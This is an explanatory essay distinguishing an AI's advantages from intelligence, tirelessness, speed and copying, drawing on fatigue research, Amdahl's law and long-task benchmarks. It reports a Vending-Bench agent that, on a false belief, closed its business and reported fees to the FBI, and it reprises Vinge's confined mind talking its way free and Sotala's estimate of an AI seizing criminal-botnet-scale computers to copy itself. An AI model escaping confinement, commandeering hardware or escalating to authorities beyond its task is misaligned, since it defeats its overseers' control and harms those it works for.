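# Higher intelligence or tireless work: where an AI's advantage over people would come from

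## The sources of an AI's advantage and how to tell them apart

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can outdo a person at mental work because it thinks better, or because it works longer, faster or in greater numbers while thinking no better than a capable person. Suppose a bank's payment software loses one transaction in a million. One system reasons about as well as a good engineer, but it searches the logs all night and all weekend and tests two hundred repairs, the last as carefully as the first. Another system reads the code for an hour and finds a cause that no engineer would have found in a whole career. Both systems fix the software, but their results would differ on a harder fault, because the tireless system can repair only what a good engineer could repair given enough time.

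Much writing about advanced AI describes both more intelligent systems and tireless ones as "superintelligence", which usually means an intellect far beyond the best human minds. Using one word for both obscures the differences between at least four sources of advantage: general cognitive ability, sustained operation, serial speed and copying.

### Definitions and isolating tests

General cognitive ability, or the quality of thinking, is how hard a problem a system can solve, and in how many fields, with a fixed amount of time and a fixed number of attempts. To isolate it, a tester gives one copy of the system one attempt at each of a series of increasingly hard problems from many fields. The tester should measure time in working steps rather than minutes, because a system that runs ten times as fast as a person can do ten hours' worth of thinking in one hour. For a language model, the kind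 of AI behind today's chatbots, the natural measure is the amount of text it produces while it reasons. As a rough check on any impressive result, the tester can also ask whether a slower worker of ordinary ability would have reached it with more time. If so, speed or stamina may explain the result just as well as ability does.

Sustained operation means working for long stretches without rest, boredom or loss of performance. It covers continuous hours, concentration and persistence, and a system can be strong in one and weak in another.

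The ability to work long hours without tiring is the simplest advantage to test. The tester sets short, unrelated tasks of equal difficulty and compares the first hour's results with the twentieth's. If the tasks were related, early mistakes would spoil later work and look like tiredness. A model that starts each task afresh should not get worse, because it carries nothing over from earlier tasks.

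Concentration is keeping to the goal and the relevant facts throughout a long task without letting errors build up. A tester can measure it by making a single connected task longer without making any step harder. A system may complete each of twenty steps separately but fail when they are combined into one task, because by the end it has lost track of a constraint from step three. This can happen even though the hardware never tires.

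Persistence is continuing to try after failure, with new attempts or new approaches. To measure it, a tester keeps the system and the problem the same, allows more attempts, and records how much the success rate rises. This requires a verifier, a test that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, such as a proof checker or a program's test suite. Persistence partly overlaps with ability, because repeating an old idea takes only stamina, but finding a new approach after many failures also takes ability.

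Serial speed is how fast one copy of a system thinks and acts, compared with a person. Running the same model for the same number of steps on faster hardware isolates its effect. The quality of the answers does not change, but they arrive sooner, which matters a great deal when there is a deadline or a rival and very little otherwise.

Copying means running many instances of the same trained system at once. The tester changes the number of copies and keeps each copy's speed and ability fixed. Copies can divide a job or all attempt the same problem. In the second case, copying can substitute for persistence, because a thousand copies with one attempt each produce much the same set of attempts as one copy with a thousand, so long as the single copy learns nothing from its failures. An experiment that increases both the number of copies and the number of attempts per copy therefore cannot separate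 their effects.

### Where the distinction comes from

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge drew an early version of this distinction in an argument about safety. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed that people could confine superhuman machines and still use their results. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, thought this hopeless. He asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, he argued, the prisoner would surely come up with advice that happened to set him free. Vinge called this fast-thinking kind of superintelligence "weak superhumanity". "Strong superhumanity" would be more than a human-equivalent mind running faster. He could not say precisely what it would be like, but he offered the analogy of a dog whose mind runs enormously faster than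 normal. He doubted that even a thousand years of a dog's life, lived at that speed, would yield a single human insight.

Vinge's argument about a speeded-up dog appeals to intuition, and its force depends partly on the choice of animal. A dog has no language and cannot write anything down. A person with pencil and paper can carry out, very slowly, any procedure that a computer can, so a speeded-up person might get much further than the comparison suggests. But the person would still have to think of the procedure, and no amount of speed guarantees that. Vinge himself added that a dog's mind might do better if someone first "cleverly rewired" it, which attributes the difference to the mind's structure rather than its speed.

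Vinge expected his weakly superhuman mind to burn out within a few weeks of outside time, a limit that later readers tend to overlook. Running serially a million times faster than a person, it would do about 19,000 years of thinking in one outside week, but it would still eventually wear out, as a person might.

*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) treats endurance separately. Kaj Sotala was then a research associate of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. The paper sorts the possible advantages of digital minds into four groups. Hardware advantages are greater serial and parallel processing power. Self-improvement advantages come from a mind's ability to rewrite its own algorithms, add new mental modules and alter its own motivation. Co-operative advantages include copying, working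 together without conflicts of interest, better communication and the direct transfer of skills. The last group, human handicaps, consists of the biases and shortcuts in human reasoning that a digital mind might lack.

Sotala lists tirelessness under self-improvement, as a matter of motivation. People suffer from procrastination, boredom, mental fatigue and burnout, and he reasons that a mind free of them would have a clear advantage. For uploads, which are human minds run as software, he cites two remedies from the researcher Carl Shulman. An operator could save a copy of the mind while it was rested and motivated, and return to that copy whenever the running one began to tire, or could edit out the neural effects of fatigue directly. An AI built from scratch might never need boredom at all. The saved copy shows why the sources of an AI's advantage are easy to confuse, since the upload's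 stamina comes from the ability to copy it.

Sotala puts no figure on the value of not tiring. He does give one for speed: a mind that runs 10% faster than its rival gains more than an extra month of thinking in a year. He also brings in Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that shows why speed and numbers are poor substitutes for each other. If a fraction *f* of a job can run in parallel, then *n* processors finish it faster than one processor by a factor of

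1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*).

If 90% of a job can be divided among processors, a thousand of them finish it slightly less than ten times as fast as one, because the remaining tenth must be done step by step. A single processor with ten times the speed would finish sooner than the thousand. The same arithmetic applies to copies of an AI system to the extent that their work resembles a program's, but it doesn't include the work of coordinating them. Sotala adds, following the computer scientist John Gustafson, that extra processors may still let a system take on a larger problem in finer detail, even when they can't finish a given problem sooner.

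The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 5*, a post from an online reading group on the book, summarises them as follows. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and is especially good at tasks that break into parts. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot, without necessarily being quicker or better at the things people can do. The post compares the three forms to a baker who bakes a cake faster, bakes more cakes, or bakes better cakes. Bostrom also holds that each form could eventually build the others.

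The same post comes closest in this early literature to a test that separates the sources of advantage. A person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a bit sooner than one. *Superintelligence 5* concedes that a multiplier for quality is harder to find, since thinking can be better in many ways and there is no agreed unit. The post also suggests that one fast mind can do anything a comparable group can do, at least as well, with the possible exception of tasks where a group benefits from its members' different knowledge and approaches. Copies of a single trained model would gain little from that exception, because they start with the same knowledge and blind spots.

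None of Bostrom's forms is about endurance. Fatigue appears in his list of ten advantages of digital minds, which AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints, but only in one sentence of a miscellaneous item on reliability, lifespan and sensors. He writes there that brains tire after a few hours of work and decay after a few decades, while microprocessors do neither. The list's best-known figure is for speed, where neurons peak at about 200 cycles a second and a modern microprocessor runs at about 2 billion, a gap of seven orders of magnitude. But the brain makes up for slow neurons by running enormous numbers of them in parallel, as Bostrom notes, so the gap between a neuron and a chip is not a measure of the gap between a person and an AI system doing the same job.

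| Source of advantage | Vinge | Sotala | Bostrom's ten advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| General cognitive ability | Strong superhumanity | Better algorithms, new mental modules, freedom from human biases | More computing elements, larger memory, new modules and algorithms |
| Sustained operation | No counterpart; the fast mind burns out | Motivation without boredom or fatigue | One sentence on fatigue |
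| Serial speed | Weak superhumanity | Greater serial processing power | Faster components and internal signals |
| Copying | No counterpart | Copying, co-operation, communication, transfer of skills | Duplication, shared goals, shared memory |

The match is inexact in places. Bostrom's remaining item, the ease of editing software, could raise any of the four. Sotala suggests that extra parallel hardware might work like a larger working memory and so make a mind more intelligent in general, and he points to the correlation between brain size and intelligence in rats, in people and across species. If so, more hardware could provide more than speed or extra copies. The larger gap is in the second row, where none of the three authors separates not tiring from keeping track of the task. A system that doesn't tire can still lose track of what it is doing.

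### Why the usual definition of intelligence hides the difference

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter looked for what psychologists' definitions of intelligence had in common and concluded, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Sotala adopts this definition, and *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) still discusses it at length. Persistence is a way of achieving goals, so the definition already includes it, which is a problem for anyone who wants to separate ability from hard work.

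The mathematical version shows how it gets in. Legg and Hutter score an agent π by

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit of complexity halves the environment's weight. The sum over environments captures breadth. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a very low score, since it plays superbly in one environment and can do nothing in the rest.

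V adds up reward over an unlimited number of turns, so an agent that stops trying after a failure collects less than an equally clever one that carries on. Legg and Hutter give an example, in a simpler setting without the cap on total reward, where the length of the run determines which of two agents earns more. One agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn and sticks to it. The other spends 80 turns exploring, at an average of 0.2, and then earns 1.0 on every turn. After 100 turns, the first agent has 90 and the second has 36. After 1,000 turns, the first has 900 and the second has 936.

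The definition doesn't measure speed. Agent and environment take turns, with no clock, so a system that needs a year per move scores the same as one that makes the same moves in a second each. The score can also include gains from copying without showing them, because the definition places no limits on the agent's inner workings, and a thousand copies that pool their answers could count as one agent.

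Legg and Hutter judge intelligence only by results, while some rival definitions make efficiency part of it. The AI researcher Pei Wang, for example, defines intelligence as adapting to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. Legg and Hutter call such clauses either superfluous or wrong. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person because its brain is smaller. This is a fair point about how people ordinarily use the word, and also about danger, since anyone who faces a capable system has to deal with what it achieves, however it does so.

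Yet Legg and Hutter concede in the same paper that solving a problem in the very long run might not take much intelligence, because trying a vast number of possible solutions may eventually produce one that works. This supports a narrower definition of intelligence. Their formula deals with the problem by letting each environment set how long a reward can be delayed. Holding time and attempts constant is blunter but more useful in practice, because the sources of an AI's advantage have different limits. Extra attempts help when there is a way to recognise success, extra copies help when the work can be divided, and extra hours add little if the system loses its way after the third. A single score for goals achieved combines all of these, so it can't be used to tell which limit a system will reach next.

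The narrower definition is also imprecise, because a model that reasons at length before it answers may try and discard a dozen ideas within what the tester records as one attempt, just as a person does on scrap paper. Noticing early that an approach is hopeless is part of thinking well, and it also saves attempts. A claim that one system is more able than another therefore holds for a stated amount of time and number of attempts, and the ranking may change if either changes.

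### Takeoff speed, influence and warning signs

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. In a hard takeoff this happens too fast for people to react properly, perhaps within weeks or hours, while a soft takeoff lasts years. The starting point is ambiguous because "human-level" can refer to the quality of a machine's thinking or to its total output. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 6*, part of a reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant remarks that a machine whose thinking reaches human quality will be superintelligent at once, given its other advantages. A machine that matches people only in total output may still think worse than they do, so its takeoff would start from a different point.

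Capabilities for influence are abilities that gain power over people, money, institutions or technology, such as persuasion, hacking, making money and strategy. Sotala separates intelligence, which rests on mental faculties, from "optimization power", an agent's general ability to achieve its goals. Optimization power also depends on the agent's allies and resources, and on its ability to get more of them. A system of ordinary intelligence could have a great deal of optimization power. Patience or sheer numbers might be enough to get it there, or it might need insight that people lack, and the answer may well differ between hacking and strategy.

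The source of an AI's advantage determines which measurements would give warning of danger. If the main danger lies in general cognitive ability, the most relevant results are those on new and difficult problems with a tight limit on attempts. If it lies in sustained operation, a model could become far more consequential without improving on those problems, and the signs would appear in its performance on long tasks and its recovery from mistakes. Changes to the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated turns, might improve that performance without a new model. If copying matters most, the number of available chips and the cost of running each copy would be better indicators than any examination of a single copy.

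Time horizon, the most widely quoted measure of progress in AI agents, mixes several sources of advantage. It is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A model may fail an eight-hour task because one step is too hard, because it loses track of the task partway through, or because it gives up after a first failure. Improvement in any of these areas lengthens the horizon. To find out which one improved, a tester has to split the task into steps, test the model on each step separately, and then vary the number of attempts on the steps it still fails.

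## How much a worker gains by never tiring, working faster and being copied

The value of never tiring depends on how much tiredness lowers people's performance, which researchers have measured in laboratories, factories and schools for about a century.

### What fatigue costs people

During the Second World War, British airmen watching radar screens for German submarines in the Bay of Biscay missed more signals the longer they watched, even though they had long training and good reason to try hard. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and he built a laboratory version of the task. Participants watched a six-inch pointer move around a plain white dial in equal steps, one each second, and reported the rare occasions when it skipped a step. *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* puts the rate at 12 skips in 20 minutes. Some participants watched for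 one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a 30-minute rest in between. Accuracy fell by about 10% after the first half-hour and then more slowly for the rest of a two-hour watch, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter from the US National Academies.

Much of this loss was easy to reverse. Shalev reports that a half-hour break restored performance completely. Another group kept watch while waiting for a telephone message. The waiting lowered their performance overall, but they improved sharply when the message, an appeal to try harder, came after an hour, so motivation must explain part of the decline. Later researchers measured separately how well watchers could tell a signal from the background and how willing they were to report one. They often found that only the willingness had dropped, perhaps because people had learned how rare the signals were.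 A machine that learned this might also start to miss signals, without any fatigue.

How much performance declines over time also depends on the task. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments in which people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed signals throughout. People who had practised a detection task until it became automatic also maintained their performance. Although Mackworth's result is good evidence about dull watching, it is weak evidence about how fast an engineer or a lawyer tires.

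The best-known evidence on long working weeks comes from British munitions factories in the First World War. In *The Productivity of Working Hours*, the economist Pencavel (2014) reanalysed records that government investigators collected there, mostly in 1916. His main data are 122 weekly figures for four groups of workers, the largest being about 100 women who machined parts for fuzes. Their weeks ranged from 24 to 72.5 hours. Output rose in proportion to hours up to about 49 hours a week. Beyond that, each extra hour added less, and total output peaked at about 63 hours. A 70-hour week produced roughly as much as a 56-hour one.

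Weeks without a free Sunday also yielded about 10% less output than other weeks of the same length. The wartime committee that commissioned the original research had described a similar effect, writing that "seven days’ labour only produces six days’ output". Pencavel estimates that 48 hours of work over six days produced slightly more than 70 hours over seven.

In the 2015 version of Pencavel's study, a 1% longer week went with only about 0.17% more output once the week passed 49 hours, according to *Does an extra hour of work produce an extra hour of output?*, soon.works' summary of research on working time. At that rate, lengthening a 49-hour week to 63 hours adds 29% to the hours and about 4% to the output.

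Pencavel points out that these figures may understate fatigue, because workers made ill by long hours stayed at home and dropped out of the data. Fatigue may also carry over. In *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours*, Pencavel (2016) compared neighbouring weeks and argued that a long one leaves too little time to recover before the next. But the factory work was heavy, repetitive and done under wartime pressure, and desk work may differ. soon.works also describes a call-centre study by Collewet and Sauermann (2017), in which 1% more hours in a day went with about 0.9% more calls, with no threshold. Neither study assigned hours at random, so something else may have driven both hours and output.

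Evidence on fatigue from classrooms is mixed. *Frontal P300 asymmetry and congruence judgment*, a study of brain responses in teenage girls, takes it as established that test scores fall over the school day. *Listening to Music and Playing Activities during Recreation between Lessons* says performance is weak first thing, improves until late morning, dips after lunch and then rises again. *Investigating the Effects of Exam Length on Performance and Cognitive Fatigue* looked at students who spent about two hours on 100-question exams. They did as well on the last 50 questions as on the first 50 in two exams, and better on the last 50 in another (79% against 74%). Two hours may be too short to tire students when a grade is at stake.

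People are usually said to manage about four hours of demanding mental work a day. That figure comes in large part from the psychologists Anders Ericsson, Ralf Krampe and Clemens Tesch-Römer, who argued in 1993 that long, effortful practice produces expert skill. They reviewed training studies that found almost no benefit from practising for more than four hours a day, and noted that famous novelists tended to write for about four hours in the morning and then rest. But they also described early experiments in which people multiplied numbers in their heads for 12 hours a day, for days on end, with hardly any measurable decline, though the participants found the work extremely unpleasant. The limit may therefore lie partly in what people can bear to do, which fits Sotala's decision to list tirelessness as a matter of motivation.

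In the 1993 study of Berlin violin students, the two stronger groups practised alone for an average of 29.8 hours a week, a little over four hours a day, and the weakest group for 13.4. *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance* (Macnamara and Maitra, 2019) repeated the study with 39 violinists in Cleveland, using interviewers who didn't know which group each violinist belonged to. The good violinists reported 30.7 hours a week and the best 22.7. Skill group accounted for 26% of the variation in practice accumulated by age 18, compared with 48% in the original study.

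In Ericsson's defence, *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice* argues that the original theory concerned only solitary practice directed by a qualified teacher. But Macnamara and Maitra also asked about teacher-designed practice, and the best violinists had done no more of it than the good ones. Both groups had practised far more than the weakest violinists, so hours clearly matter, but hours did not separate the best from the good. Four hours a day is not a firm ceiling either. One violinist claimed to practise 45.5 hours a week, or six and a half a day, although the students' diaries suggest that they tended to overestimate.

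### The value of the extra hours

A year has 8,760 hours. A person who works 40 hours a week for 48 weeks gives 1,920 of them, and if four hours of each working day are concentrated, 960 of those are hours of full concentration. Suppose that an AI system thinks exactly as well and as fast as this person but never stops. It has

8,760 / 1,920 ≈ 4.6

times as many working hours, and 8,760 / 960 ≈ 9 times as many concentrated ones. Continuous work alone cannot be worth more than that. Nights and weekends supply a factor of 4.2, and holidays supply the rest.

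Even these figures are generous. The factor of 9 treats the other half of a person's working day as worthless, though it includes meetings and routine jobs that somebody has to do. The advantage also falls to about 3.4 against someone who works 49 hours every week of the year, which was the longest week at which the munitions workers' output kept pace with their hours. And the calculation assumes that the machine works as well in its last hour as in its first, which is a strong assumption for any task where it has to remember what it did at the start.

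Employers can already get round-the-clock work by hiring people in shifts. Keeping one post staffed all year takes between four and five people working 40-hour weeks. Some munitions factories ran day and night this way, with the same women alternating between a week of days and a week of nights, and Pencavel estimates that their hourly output was about 9% higher at night. Compared with a well-run rota, a tireless worker saves only the handovers and the wages. Handing over a half-finished shell takes almost no time, while handing over a half-understood fault in a payment system can take most of a day. The advantage of one continuous worker is therefore probably larger in mental work than in a factory.

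Claims about AI that works "24/7" often far exceed what the extra hours can provide. The table compares some typical claims with the hours available to one system working nonstop at human speed.

| Claim | Hours a person would need | Hours available | Factor still to explain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A week's work in a weekend | 40 | 48 | None |
| A month's work between 5 p.m. and 9 a.m. | 160 | 16 | 10 |
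| A year's work in a week | 1,920 | 168 | 11 |
| The work of 100 people for a year | 192,000 | 8,760 | 22 |

Counting only a person's concentrated hours halves the factors in the last column. The remaining factors have to come from serial speed, copying or better thinking. Tirelessness alone explains why a system can answer a customer at three in the morning, or keep watching a network over a holiday, when otherwise nobody would.

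### Restarting a rested copy

Carl Shulman, whom Sotala cites, suggested in 2010 that a tired upload could be restored from a copy saved while the mind was rested. The restored upload would need no time to recover, whereas Mackworth's participants needed half an hour.

A restarted copy knows nothing that its predecessor learned after the save. That hardly matters for watching a pointer, where each half-hour is much like the last, but in a long negotiation or a mathematical proof, the new copy has to read its predecessor's notes. If each copy runs for four hours and spends the first half-hour reading, that still leaves 21 hours of fresh work a day. The greater loss is whatever the notes leave out, such as a suspicion too vague to write down. Saving the mind later in the job would preserve more of what it has learned, but also its tiredness.

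Language models have a similar problem when a harness starts a new session from a written summary of the old one. The model doesn't need the new session to recover from fatigue, but it still depends on the summary.

An operator could run many copies of the same saved, rested mind at once. If a thousand copies filled a thousand jobs, the gain from copying would far exceed the gain from rest.

### Speed, copying and the automated firm

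The length of the year doesn't limit the gains from speed or copying. A system that runs ten times as fast as a person does 87,600 hours of human-speed work in a year, and a thousand copies at human speed do 8.76 million. Copies are also quick to produce. Sotala cites American estimates of $216,000 to $252,000 for raising a child to the age of 18, after which many people still need years of training. A copy of a trained digital mind needs only hardware to run on.

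Dwarkesh Patel, whose podcast often covers AI, based a theory of the firm on this difference in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), an essay he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. He thinks that people who picture advanced AI as a very smart assistant available day and night underestimate how much will change, because they overlook the collective advantages of digital workers, which have "nothing to do with raw IQ". He is 25% confident that the essay roughly describes such firms.

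Patel's argument starts with copying. Once a firm has an AI as good as its best engineer, it can run a million copies, each with the unwritten knowledge that makes the engineer valuable. The firm can spread the cost of training over all the copies, so it makes sense to train the AI far more deeply than any person. It can also copy managers and whole teams that work well together. Google's chief executive cannot personally supervise 200,000 employees, but Patel imagines copies of an AI chief executive replacing the company's 30,000 middle managers, reviewing every change to its software and handling every negotiation, all with the same aims.

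Merging, a more radical step, would have a central system absorb what every copy had learned from its own customers and projects. Patel suggests doing this through written summaries, direct exchange of the models' internal representations, or edits to the weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. People can use only written summaries. A new employee may need years to learn what a colleague knows, whereas a merged system could pass on a useful discovery to every copy. Patel also expects firms to evolve faster, because a successful automated firm could copy itself with its skills and working habits intact, which human firms rarely manage.

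Patel's essay does not show that copying can replace ability, though his claim about raw IQ could easily be read that way. *What fully automated firms will look like* starts from AI that can do basically anything a person can do, and its examples are copies of exceptional engineers and executives. A million copies of a mediocre engineer would make a very different company. Patel assumes high general cognitive ability and asks what copying adds to it.

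The gain from copying also depends heavily on whether copies can merge what they learn. Without merging, a million copies would start with the same knowledge but then learn different things, and they would have to update one another by sending messages, as employees do now. They would still avoid some of the conflicts of interest found in human firms, but they would not achieve the "approximately no miscommunication, ever again" that Patel describes. In a note, he considers whether AI systems should keep communicating in discrete symbols, because having to compress a thought can improve it.

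Identical managers bring a further risk, since a misjudgement by the original may reappear in every copy. Patel partly answers this by accepting, following the writer Gwern Branwen, that a firm's internal planning needs an outside test, which in a market is profit and loss. But that test is slower than the planning. An automated firm might draw up a thousand product strategies in an afternoon and then wait a year to find out whether customers liked the one it chose.

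### Where extra labour stops helping

Amdahl's law applies to such waits as well as to processors. The steps that nobody can hurry limit the gain from speeding up the rest. Suppose that a new medical device takes 100 days to prepare, of which 60 are engineering and 40 are spent waiting for parts and for patients to try it. A tireless engineer working 4.6 times as many hours would finish the engineering in 13 days. The whole project would then take 53 days, which is about 1.9 times as fast. If the engineering went a thousand times faster, the project would still take just over 40 days, or 2.5 times as fast. Beyond that point, the firm would save more time by finding a quicker supplier than by finding a better engineer.

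Software development offers a partial test, because researchers can count both the code people write and the products they release. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%. If the top figure means that coding became 2.8 times as fast, and the whole process became 1.3 times as fast, Amdahl's law gives a rough estimate that coding had been 36% of the work. The rest would have been tasks such as deciding what to build, reviewing and testing.

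The true share could be quite different. The 180% is the top of a range, and progress may have sped up less than activity did, since some of the extra code may have been of little use. Firms may also have chosen to put more into each release. He et al. (2026) report a similar increase at an intermediate stage. Among 802 developers, pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) rose to 2.09 times their baseline, but a proposed change still has to pass review and be useful. Counts like these are reasonable evidence of more labour, but they overstate the gain in finished products wherever the later steps have not sped up too.

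### What machine hours cost

Every hour that an AI system works uses computing power. *What fully automated firms will look like* treats this as the main cost of an automated firm, where computing power, unlike talent, would be scarce. Patel writes that one more copy of a brilliant engineer might cost pennies, while the most important decisions would justify enormous spending. He suggests that Google could sensibly spend $100 billion a year on running an AI chief executive that simulates the results of different strategies.

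If a buyer pays for the amount of computing used, running one copy of an AI for 24 hours costs about the same as running 24 copies for one hour. When the work divides easily, such as checking 24 unrelated contracts, the buyer has no reason to pay extra for a system that can run all night, and will probably prefer results within the hour. A system that can keep working for long periods is worth paying extra for when each step of the work depends on the one before.

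The price of an hour is also a poor guide to the price of a result. Let an AI system cost *c* per hour and take *h* hours over each attempt at a task. If a person paid *w* per hour needs *r* hours to check an attempt, and a fraction *p* of attempts succeed, the average cost of a success is

(*ch* + *wr*) / *p*.

In an invented but plausible case, a system costs $10 an hour and works for eight hours on each attempt, and a person paid $60 an hour spends one hour checking the result. If half the attempts succeed, each success costs $280, compared with $480 for a person who does the same job in eight hours. If only a quarter succeed, each success costs $560, so the person is cheaper even though the system costs a sixth as much per hour. The formula assumes that the checker catches every failure and that failed attempts do no damage, and both assumptions favour the system.

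Computing power also limits the number of copies, and estimates of that number depend heavily on how much each copy needs. In 2012 Sotala estimated that a digital mind could run 12,000 copies if it took over about 350,000 personal computers, as many as the largest criminal networks of the time controlled. He assumed that each computer would be a hundred times as powerful as those of 2012, and that a mind would need 10^13 calculations per second. But the estimates he cites for the needs of a mind range from 10^11 calculations per second for an efficient AI to 10^25 for a detailed upload. At 10^11, the same computers could run 1.2 million copies. At 10^18, the bottom of the range for uploads, they could not run even one at normal speed.

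A milder version of the same trade-off applies to today's language models. A model that reasons for longer before it answers may do better work, but it uses more computation for each answer, so the same chips can run fewer copies.

Cheap copies may also lower the value of what they produce. The economist Robin Hanson argues that owners would keep making digital workers as long as each one earned more than its hardware cost, and that competition would push wages down to that cost. A firm that rented a tireless worker would then gain little over its rivals, because they could rent copies of the same worker at the same price.

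## Staying on course through a long task

The estimate that a machine has 4.6 times a person's working hours assumes that the machine works as well in its last hour as in its first. Machines don't get tired, but their work often gets worse over a long task in which each step depends on earlier ones. Each step is another chance to make a mistake, and an unnoticed mistake can spoil whatever the system builds on it.

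### How small errors add up

Suppose that a system gets each step of a task right with probability *p*, that one slip has no effect on the chance of the next, and that a single mistake ruins the result. The system then completes *n* steps with probability *p*^*n*, and the length it completes half the time is

ln(0.5) / ln(*p*).

At 99% accuracy per step, a system has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing 693. A test of single steps would show a gain of less than one percentage point, even though the system could finish tasks ten times as long. Halving a small error rate roughly doubles the length, however small the rate already is. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that shrinking gains on short tests are compatible with exponential growth in the length of tasks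 that models complete.

Tasks have to be much shorter when the results must be dependable. If the whole task has to succeed 99 times in 100, the system with 99% accuracy per step can take only one step, and the one with 99.9% accuracy can take about ten.

Most real tasks can still succeed after some mistakes if somebody notices them in time. If the system repairs a fraction *r* of its errors before they do damage, the chance of ruining the task at each step falls from 1 − *p* to (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*). A system that is right 99% of the time and repairs nine errors in ten therefore has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 693 steps, the same as one that is right 99.9% of the time and repairs none. A system with only 95% accuracy could do better still if it repaired 99% of its errors, reaching about 1,386 steps at the same odds, although the repairs take extra time.

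Checking can also do harm. If each check has a probability *f* of spoiling a step that was right, the failure rate per step becomes

(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) + *pf*.

If *p* is 99%, *r* is 90% and checking spoils one step in 200, the length drops from 693 steps to about 116. Careful checking is worthwhile only if the checker is considerably more reliable than the work.

### Models that know every step and still fail

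Some long tasks fail because one step is too hard. Sinha and colleagues designed an experiment to rule out this cause. They gave language models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The model was given both the plan (the words) and the knowledge (the dictionary), so the experiment tested only its execution.

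All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. But Qwen3-32B, the best performer in this part of the study, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant accuracy of 95.5% per step would produce the same result, but the model's accuracy was much higher than that at the start. The models also had much less trouble looking up a number or adding two numbers as separate tasks than doing both while keeping a total.

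Accuracy per step fell as the runs went on, and Sinha and colleagues separated two causes by editing the record of earlier turns. When they replaced every earlier answer with a correct one, the smaller models still did worse at turn 100 than at turn 1, so the length of the text explained part of the decline. Inserting wrong answers lowered accuracy further, and inserting more of them lowered it more. They call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. A plausible cause is that training teaches a language model to continue a text in the likeliest way, and after a page of wrong sums, another wrong sum is likely. Very large models handled the length nearly perfectly when the record was free of errors, but errors in the record still lowered their accuracy.

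From outside, self-conditioning looks a lot like fatigue, but an operator can restore the model's performance by deleting earlier turns from its context. Sinha and colleagues found that models lasted longer when they could see only the most recent turns, because the running total was all they needed to remember. An engineer tracing a payment fault would also need to remember which repairs had already failed, and why.

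Ordinary models still became less accurate as the record filled with errors, even when they were asked to write out their reasoning before answering. Versions of Qwen3 that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards success, stayed equally accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Their written reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Telling models to recheck the total on every turn worked less well. Some reached their text limit sooner, and the reasoning models often made mistakes while rechecking.

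Written reasoning let models complete far longer runs within a single turn. Sinha and colleagues gave models many words at once and looked for the longest list they could add up with at least 80% success. GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Without written reasoning, even large models failed beyond about six steps. If errors occurred at a constant rate, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 9,750 steps. Taking a majority vote among parallel answers, with the same total amount of text, helped only marginally, so one longer line of reasoning worked much better than several parallel ones.

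Developers now usually use reinforcement learning to train their leading models to reason, so self-conditioning is probably a smaller problem than it was for the ordinary models in this study. It may persist in messier work. Sinha and colleagues reviewed annotated failures from three tests of AI agents and judged that between 20% and 48% resembled self-conditioning, depending on the test. For instance, an agent would keep rewording the same search and paging through irrelevant results. They made these judgements by hand, and the wrong step is harder to identify in such tasks.

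### Losing track of a business

Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, tested whether a language model could stay on course while running one vending machine in a simulated business. The model orders stock, sets prices, collects the takings and pays a small daily fee. They kept each job very simple so that the difficulty would lie in doing them coherently over a long period. The agents' performance often deteriorated as the simulation went on.

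The agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or went off on long digressions and seldom returned to the task. In one run, a model assumed that a delivery had arrived when it hadn't, failed to restock the machine and decided to close the business. The simulation kept charging the $2 daily fee, and the model reported this to the FBI as a cybercrime. The breakdowns did not cluster around the time when a model's memory filled up, which suggests that the agents had more trouble correcting false beliefs than storing information.

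Andon Labs later released Vending-Bench 2. According to *AutoVend* (2026), a newer test of the same kind, this version lasts a simulated year, and in its Arena variant several agents compete, each running one machine. A longer simulation tests endurance better, but the final bank balance still depends on both keeping track of orders and pricing well, and in the Arena it also depends on the rivals. *AutoVend* also points out that final outcomes explain little about why an agent succeeded. Several recent tests therefore trace gains and losses back to individual actions.

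### What a time horizon measures

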